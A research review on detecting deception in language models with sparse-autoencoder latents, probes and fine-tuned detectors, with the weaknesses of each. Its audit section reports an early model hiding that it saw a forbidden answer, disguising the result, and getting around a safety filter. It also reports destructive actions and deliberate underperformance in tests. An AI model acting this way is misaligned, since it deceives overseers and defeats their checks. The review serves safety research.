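This shows that latents for secrecy can control whether a model keeps a secret. It doesn't show that they control lying, because the experiment would count a polite refusal to reveal the key as deceptive. Lim and colleagues also went further than switching the latents off, subtracting five times each latent's value, which left it at minus four times its original strength. Raising the ten latents was much less specific. It made the model conceal the key in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also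 reveal the key in half of the cases where it had concealed it.

The comparison groups came from the same list of 112 latents, all of which had already flipped at least one answer, so we don't know how often unrelated latents would have worked at this strength.

### A latent for a bad character

The best-known success in finding a latent of this kind started from a change in behaviour instead of a label. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers trained versions of GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect advice, and the models then behaved badly on unrelated questions too. They used their SAE to find the latents that had changed most, then tested which of them affected the bad behaviour.

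The most important was a "toxic persona" latent, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Raising it in the original model produced bad behaviour, and lowering it in the retrained models reduced that behaviour. A latent that responds to other people's bad behaviour can therefore also influence the model's own, which complicates the distinction between latents for talking about bad behaviour and latents for engaging in it.

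However, the toxic persona latent represents a type of character, so it is not a reliable way to detect lies. Such a character may be openly cruel without deceiving anyone, and a model could tell a polite lie to protect a user's feelings without adopting a toxic persona.

### Latents in safety audits

Developers have begun to use latents to investigate real behaviour. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic says it experimented with SAE latents as practical tools for its alignment assessment. By April, when it published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was using them to search records of that model's training.

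An automated process used contrastive selection to choose latents for concepts such as deception and cheating. It then flagged a training transcript if one of these latents reached a value in the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model in the transcripts was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying groups that remained.

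The filtering step is a practical way to handle co-occurrence, because the latent does not have to separate deceit from fiction if a later step can. Filtering is probably also necessary, because if a monitor watched 50 latents that each fired independently on 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 39% of those transcripts would trigger at least one latent.

In one episode, an early version of Mythos Preview had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It accidentally searched too broadly and saw the answer. It then submitted that answer without disclosing this, and widened its margin of error to look less suspicious. No worrying latent fired during the careless search. Latents for cheating fired once the answer appeared, and latents for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation fired while the model disguised the result.

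The contrast between the accident and the cover-up is good evidence that the latents tracked something relevant. But the model was also reasoning in words about how suspicious its answer would look, so the latents could have been responding to those words.

Another episode is more convincing on this point. A safety filter had blocked a dangerous setting in a script, and the model planned to get around the block by leaving the setting out and writing a comment telling the user to add it later. Latents for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired as it wrote the comment, even though the text mentioned none of these. But a second tool, which turns activations into written descriptions and sometimes invents details, suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. The latents may have represented getting around a check without intending to mislead anyone.

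Anthropic also found that raising a latent for a forbidden action could suppress the action. In one test, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Lowering a latent for unsafe and risky code made it do the task by ordinary means instead. Raising the same latent also reduced the searching, because the model detected the danger and refused. In some other tests, a moderate increase encouraged bad behaviour and a larger one prevented it. A latent can therefore be relevant to deception even if raising it does not make the model lie more.

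Later audits took a similar approach. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that it was overstepping. Such analyses can provide evidence about the knowledge that deception requires, which is difficult to establish from a model's output.

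The audits show that latents can help find misconduct, but they don't measure how much misconduct the latents miss. A search that starts from active latents will not find lies told while those latents were inactive. The two cover-ups that Anthropic examined in detail came from early versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in the final version.

### Was it a lie at all?

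Part of the disagreement between these results comes from what each test counts as deception.

| Test | What counts as deceptive | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting a word, Claude 3 Sonnet | The model claims to have forgotten it | Knowledge that the claim is false |
| Secret Agenda | The model names the wrong party | An aim to mislead anyone outside the game |
| Insider trading, DeLeeuw and colleagues | The model makes the trade | A false statement |
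| Secret key, Lim and colleagues | The model does not reveal the key | A false statement |
| Concealing and confessing | A prepared answer hides the objective | The model's own decision to conceal |
| Cover-ups, Mythos Preview | The model hides how it got its result | Little, but there are only two detailed cases |

The Secret Agenda row is the most debatable. The model has been told its role, so it has enough information to recognize that its answer is false, and it answers falsely to win. But the user set up the game and asked it to play ruthlessly. If the model represents this as acting a part, a latent for deceiving people should perhaps not activate. A latent for bluffing in games might activate instead, and a search for the word "deception" could easily miss it.

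### Why a deception latent might stay silent

The simplest explanation is that the label is wrong. Automatic labels usually come from the passages where a latent fires most, and for deceit these will tend to be passages that discuss it rather than lies themselves. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in latents for reasoning, many of which responded to a few inserted words. The SAE may also have no latent for the act of lying if its training text contained too few lies that the model could recognise.

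Absorption could also keep a general deception latent from firing wherever a more specific latent fires instead, just as the latent for "starts with S" did not fire on "short". In Gemma, the secrecy latent is an obvious candidate for the more specific latent because it fired when the others did not, but nobody has reported checking whether it supplies the missing deception direction.

Mixing seems less likely for at least one of the silent latents. If the latent for falsehoods in political speech were a blend of politics and lying, it should have fired strongly when a Fascist candidate lied about his party during an election. Other latents might still blend deceit with crime or betrayal, which are less common in the game.

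Deception may also have no single direction. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to remove deception from DistilGPT-2, a very small language model. He removed up to 50 supposed deception latents at a time, retrained the model on false statements, and repeated this ten times. Measured deception fell after each removal and returned with each round of training, while the model got steadily worse at predicting ordinary text.

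Kapelko takes this as evidence that deception is spread widely through the model, but the evidence is weak. Training a model on false statements should teach it to produce them again regardless of where the original ability was stored. His score for choosing latents can also favor ones that don't distinguish false statements from true ones, because it divides a latent's highest value on false statements by its average value on true ones. A latent that fires at strength 1 on 1% of each set scores 100, while one that fires at strength 1 on every false statement and 10% of the true ones scores only 10. Since he did not remove random latents for comparison, the damage to the model may have had nothing to do with deception.

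Information about deception does seem to survive in all the SAE's latents together. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that classifiers using all the latents from one layer of Gemma-2-27B detected deception about as well as classifiers using the model's raw activations. This makes it less likely that SAEs discard this information, but it fits several of the other explanations, since a classifier can combine many latents that each detect deception poorly.

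### Separating the explanations

A good test would keep a statement's wording the same and change only whether it is true. The Snail and Slug game could do this with four cases.

| The model's real team | It says "I am a Snail" | It says "I am a Slug" |
|---|---|---|
| Snail | True | False |
| Slug | False | True |

Each team and each sentence appears in one true case and one false case. A latent that represents only the model's team, or only the words it is saying, will therefore have the same average value for lies and for truths, while a latent that represents lying will have different averages. The model needs a motive for both kinds of lie, so half of the games would have to reward it for passing as a Slug. DeLeeuw and colleagues already have a variant like this, in which the leader of the Truthers has to convince the other players that it is a Liar.

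Researchers could then repeat the four cases with and without talk about deceit in the game's rules, and again outside a game, with a user who relies on the answer. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | What we should see |
|---|---|
| Wrong label | The latent responds to talk about deceit but not to the difference between true and false |
| Absorption | The latent responds to some kinds of lie, and on the others one more specific latent supplies the missing direction |
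| Mixing | The latent responds to lies mainly when its other concept is present, and also fires on that concept alone |
| No single direction | A probe trained on one kind of lie fails on another, although each kind has a probe that works |
| Role-play | The latent responds to lies outside the game but not to the same lies inside it |

More than one explanation could apply to the same latent. A latent might have both a misleading label and gaps, in which case correcting the label would not make it reliable.

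Cases of deception outside a game are the hardest to collect, because developers train their models not to lie to users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model complies more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt asks it to state something it knows to be false and the harm seems low. Researchers could use these cases by pairing each prompt with one for which the same statement is true, and seeing which latents activate differently.

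## Training a lie detector with labels instead

If no latent fires reliably on lies, the SAE may have failed to separate lying from the concepts around it, or lying and those concepts may always have appeared together in its training text. Training a detector on labelled examples helps to distinguish these explanations. If the detector succeeds where the latents fail, the problem is probably the SAE. If it fails in the same way, we should suspect the data, or doubt that lying is a single thing inside a model.

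### SAE latents against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 latents of a Gemma-2-9B SAE whose average values differed most between the two classes. They compared this probe with a linear probe on the raw activations and four other standard classifiers.

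To keep the comparison fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and then measures it on test data. When SAE probes were among the options, the practitioner chose one on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not help when examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong.

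They also tended to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not fire on the French phrase.

The best result for SAEs came from data with bad labels, a standard set of sentences marked as grammatical or not. A vote among three language models disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. On those sentences, a classifier using one latent matched the vote more often than a linear probe did. A single latent has less freedom to fit mistakes in the labels, which could help in detecting deception, where the labels are often doubtful.

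An earlier Anthropic study found a small advantage for SAE probes. Its SAE probes used each latent's highest value across a text, and its comparison probes used each raw dimension's highest value, although individual dimensions seldom mean much. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used the latents' highest values, SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, but only 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also learn which tokens to use. Later comparisons, including the text-classification tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, found similar results.

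### Probes for deceptive intent

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues built the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Each training pair contains the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. Because the statement is identical, the probe can only distinguish the two versions by what the instruction changed in the activations. The researchers also left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the word that makes the sentence true or false. This should make it learn to detect intent rather than whether the statement is true.

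The probe did well on much richer cases. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that its AUROC exceeded 0.96 on tests such as concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. In a role-playing test, it reportedly caught 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless ones. But Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code did not set the threshold as the paper described. Correcting this reduced the catch rate to 73.2%.

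Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a problem when deception is rare. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, the corrected probe would catch about 73 of the 100 deceptive responses in a set of 100,000 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others.

The probe also often mistakes fiction and harmless role-play for deception. Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe the same way on Gemma-2-9B and tested it on ten datasets, where its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the model is told to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.374 on a test in which the model is pressured to contradict facts it knows. In one example from the second test, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who is supposed to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flags its truthful answer to a question about a software fault. The researchers suggest that the probe may flag true statements as deceptive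 when the role calls for a lie.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and dishonest instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. The best single wording raised the average AUROC to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each dataset raised it to 0.797, although that choice used the test results.

Probes trained directly on part of each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the examples, and the general probe had learned a different distinction. However, some of the near-perfect scores may come from cues specific to each dataset.

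*Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject, such as geography, and the probe then separated lies from honest answers about science and history without error. But every lie followed the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe could have achieved its perfect score by learning to recognize the invitation.

### Liars' Bench and its successor

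In *Liars' Bench* (2025), Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues collected lies that open models produced themselves, varying the reason for lying and the subject of the lie. Existing detectors were often close to chance, especially when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. In one test, a model trained to assume that the user is a particular gender denies knowing the user's gender, and its denial looks exactly like an honest answer from an ordinary model.

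*Beyond Liars' Bench* trained probes on 1,000 examples from a separate collection that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four Liars' Bench sets. The table gives AUROCs for a linear probe on Gemma-2-27B, using either raw activations or about 131,000 SAE latents from the same layer. The last column is for a new probe trained on half of each test set, using raw activations recorded after a follow-up question about deception.

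| Test set | What the model lies about | Raw activations | SAE latents | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, such as whether it is human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Harm pressure, choice | The answer to a hazardous question | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

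SAE latents did no better overall, but the researchers thought they might help under harm pressure. The AUROCs barely support this, since the largest gain in either harm-pressure set was 0.01 across six kinds of probe. With SAE latents, one probe caught more lies in the knowledge set (36% against 20%), but its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.48, so it was probably flagging more honest answers too.

Probes on the raw activations failed too, so the SAE is unlikely to be the main obstacle in these tests. More complicated probes helped only occasionally, and training on all the types of lie together was never the best option.

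An AUROC of 0.35 is worse than guessing, and the same test on another model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, gave about 0.14. *Beyond Liars' Bench* concludes that the model represents a direct fabrication and a denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. A simpler possibility is that the probe tracked something other than honesty, such as whether an answer breaks a rule. In this test, the honest answer admits to dangerous knowledge, and the lie is the cautious reply that safety training encourages.

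### Breaking the link between truth and its cues

Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested that kind of explanation directly in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B a sum and told it to answer in square brackets. They then supplied either the correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that tracks truth should favor the correct answer, and one that tracks obedience should favor the answer in square brackets.

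Seven of the eight earlier probes scored below chance on this test, including the main Goldowsky-Dill probe, which had an AUROC of 0.17. A second test made the false answer more likely in context, and a third gave the model a character who privately believes something false. The probe that passed the first test had its direction reversed on some of the other tests, so it was no more reliable. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests.

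The main experiment used 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun circles the Earth. Most probes separated the characters' false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But the two sets of answers also followed different system prompts. When the researchers put both answers after the character's prompt, the Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.44.

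Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own linear probe on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols. Some of their examples have a system prompt with an instruction to give the wrong answer, followed by either the right or the wrong answer. In those examples, the right answer goes against the instruction and is unlikely.

| Linear probe | Characters, separate prompts | Characters, same prompt | Square brackets |
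|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts only | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| With demands for wrong answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The two probes have the same form and differ mainly in their training examples, although the second was also trained on one more subject. The comparison is the clearest evidence that the training data cause much of the trouble, and it supports the earlier advice to train a probe on all four combinations of a concept and its companion.

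The perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising because the researchers chose their training examples to remove that cue. The character results are more impressive, but other cues probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe passed all three cue tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt. All the tests also use well-known facts, so the new probe may be detecting agreement with common text, as the toy model of truth directions would predict.

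The new probe detects statements that contradict what the ordinary assistant would say. It would flag an actor playing a flat-earther as readily as a model trying to mislead someone, so it doesn't separate deception from role-play.

### Fine-tuning a model to report lies

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of whole language models so that the models would answer whether a transcript contained a lie, instead of training probes on activations. They described this work in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog.

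The dataset contains about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. Usually, a model first answered a question asked neutrally, to record its belief, and then answered it again under some pressure to lie. If the answers conflicted, GPT-5 reviewed the case with full information about the correct answer. This review changed about a quarter of the labels.

The settings varied widely. In one, a model acting as a family's spokesperson denies a relative's criminal conviction. In another, a chess model chooses a weaker move after a warning that its developers will delete it if it plays too well. In a third, a model sees examples in which the starred answer is always right, then a question with a star beside a wrong answer. It picks the starred answer and gives a reason that doesn't mention the star.

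The researchers trained Gemma 3 models on half the types of lie, using about 5,000 examples per run, and tested them on the other half. On the types included in training, training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, AUROC stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than without training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not help with new types.

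When the training transferred, it did so between superficially similar cases. Training the detector to spot a model that denies being able to work with ASCII text also helped it spot a model deliberately playing weak chess, and both cases involve a claim of inability. Training on factual lies did not help with role-play.

A fine-tuned model can combine information in far more complicated ways than a linear probe, but it failed on new lies. This suggests that a more powerful tool will not be enough if it can still learn the form of each setting from the examples.

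Another reason the star example may be impossible is that the model may have no access to the star's influence on its choice when it writes its explanation. It would then be inventing a plausible reason without concealing anything, and training cannot teach it to report information it cannot access.

### What a large prompted model can detect

Hopkins and colleagues also found that Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, judged the transcripts with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 using simple prompting and no training. This result seems to contradict their paper's title. It shows that a capable model could recognize most of these lies, including types that the smaller fine-tuned models missed.

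The score shows very little about Qwen's internals. A large model may be able to identify the correct answer, and it can detect when a conversation gives someone a motive to lie. In some settings, the system prompt instructed the model to lie. GPT-5 also produced the labels from the same conversations, so the score partly measures how well two large models agree.

Models of every size did better when asked whether an assistant in a transcript had lied than when asked whether they had lied themselves. If they were relying on private access to their own dishonesty, we would expect them to do better on their own lies. The result therefore provides no evidence either way about whether Qwen has a clean internal feature for deception.

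Cooney and colleagues found that how well a reader detects lies depends heavily on what the transcript reveals. They asked GPT-5.5 Pro to judge transcripts of models instructed to lie about trivia, with those instructions removed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was above 0.9 for most models that write out their reasoning. It was only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning. A Goldowsky-Dill probe on Llama's activations scored 0.84 on the same task. Activations can therefore help when the text gives no sign of a lie, provided the lies resemble those the probe was trained on.

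### Whether the labels are right

These comparisons all assume that someone can tell which examples are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have examples of strategic deception they can label with confidence, because the labels depend on a model's beliefs and goals.

Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what the opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum. A detector that works on such a model might not work on one that plans its lies, or vice versa.

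Role-play is another source of doubt, as in the Secret Agenda game. In a test from the MASK honesty benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro played a Secret Service agent who hides a security breach from the President. Its reply included stage directions for the agent's posture and expression, as if it were fiction. The benchmark would label the reply dishonest, but it may have been role-play rather than an attempt to deceive.

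A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to drop the claim. But after the MASK role-plays, asking it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. A false claim to be Qwen may therefore be a mistake rather than a lie, even though the same model gives its real name in other conversations.

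Labels can also contain ordinary mistakes. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the Liars' Bench harm-pressure choices for Llama 3.3 70B, and it disagreed with 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If a third of the supposed lies were really honest answers, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 0.83 when measured against those labels.

One reply to Smith and colleagues is to ignore intent and look for any statement that a model believes to be false, as *Liars' Bench* does. This makes examples easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Von Klinski and colleagues define a model's belief as whatever the ordinary assistant says consistently when it has no reason to lie. This definition gives clear labels but counts role-play as lying.

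To look for better evidence of belief, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to act on a hidden belief and deny it when asked. They kept only the lies where the model's written reasoning stated the belief. For example, one version uses feminine forms when it translates a user's sentence into French, then denies knowing that the user is a woman.

The detectors still did poorly with these more careful labels. The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on lies the model was trained to tell. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was a threshold that didn't suit the new examples. Another probe, which reads the activations when a model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. On the gender secret, this second probe scored 0.85 when the model was instructed by a prompt, so its failure after training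 seems to result from the training rather than the kind of lie.

Poor labels therefore cannot explain all the failures. But Smith and colleagues warn that a detector could learn to recognize only lies that a model describes in its reasoning, which may differ from lies it never describes. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a related circularity, since proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. Their tests can therefore include only lies that some method can catch.

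Different lies may also have nothing in common inside a model. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. An opponent can learn to expect the tactic, although each move comes from a separate search and nothing in the program represents the tactic. If deception works like this in a language model, accurate labels would still describe its behaviour, but a probe or an SAE would have no single feature to find.
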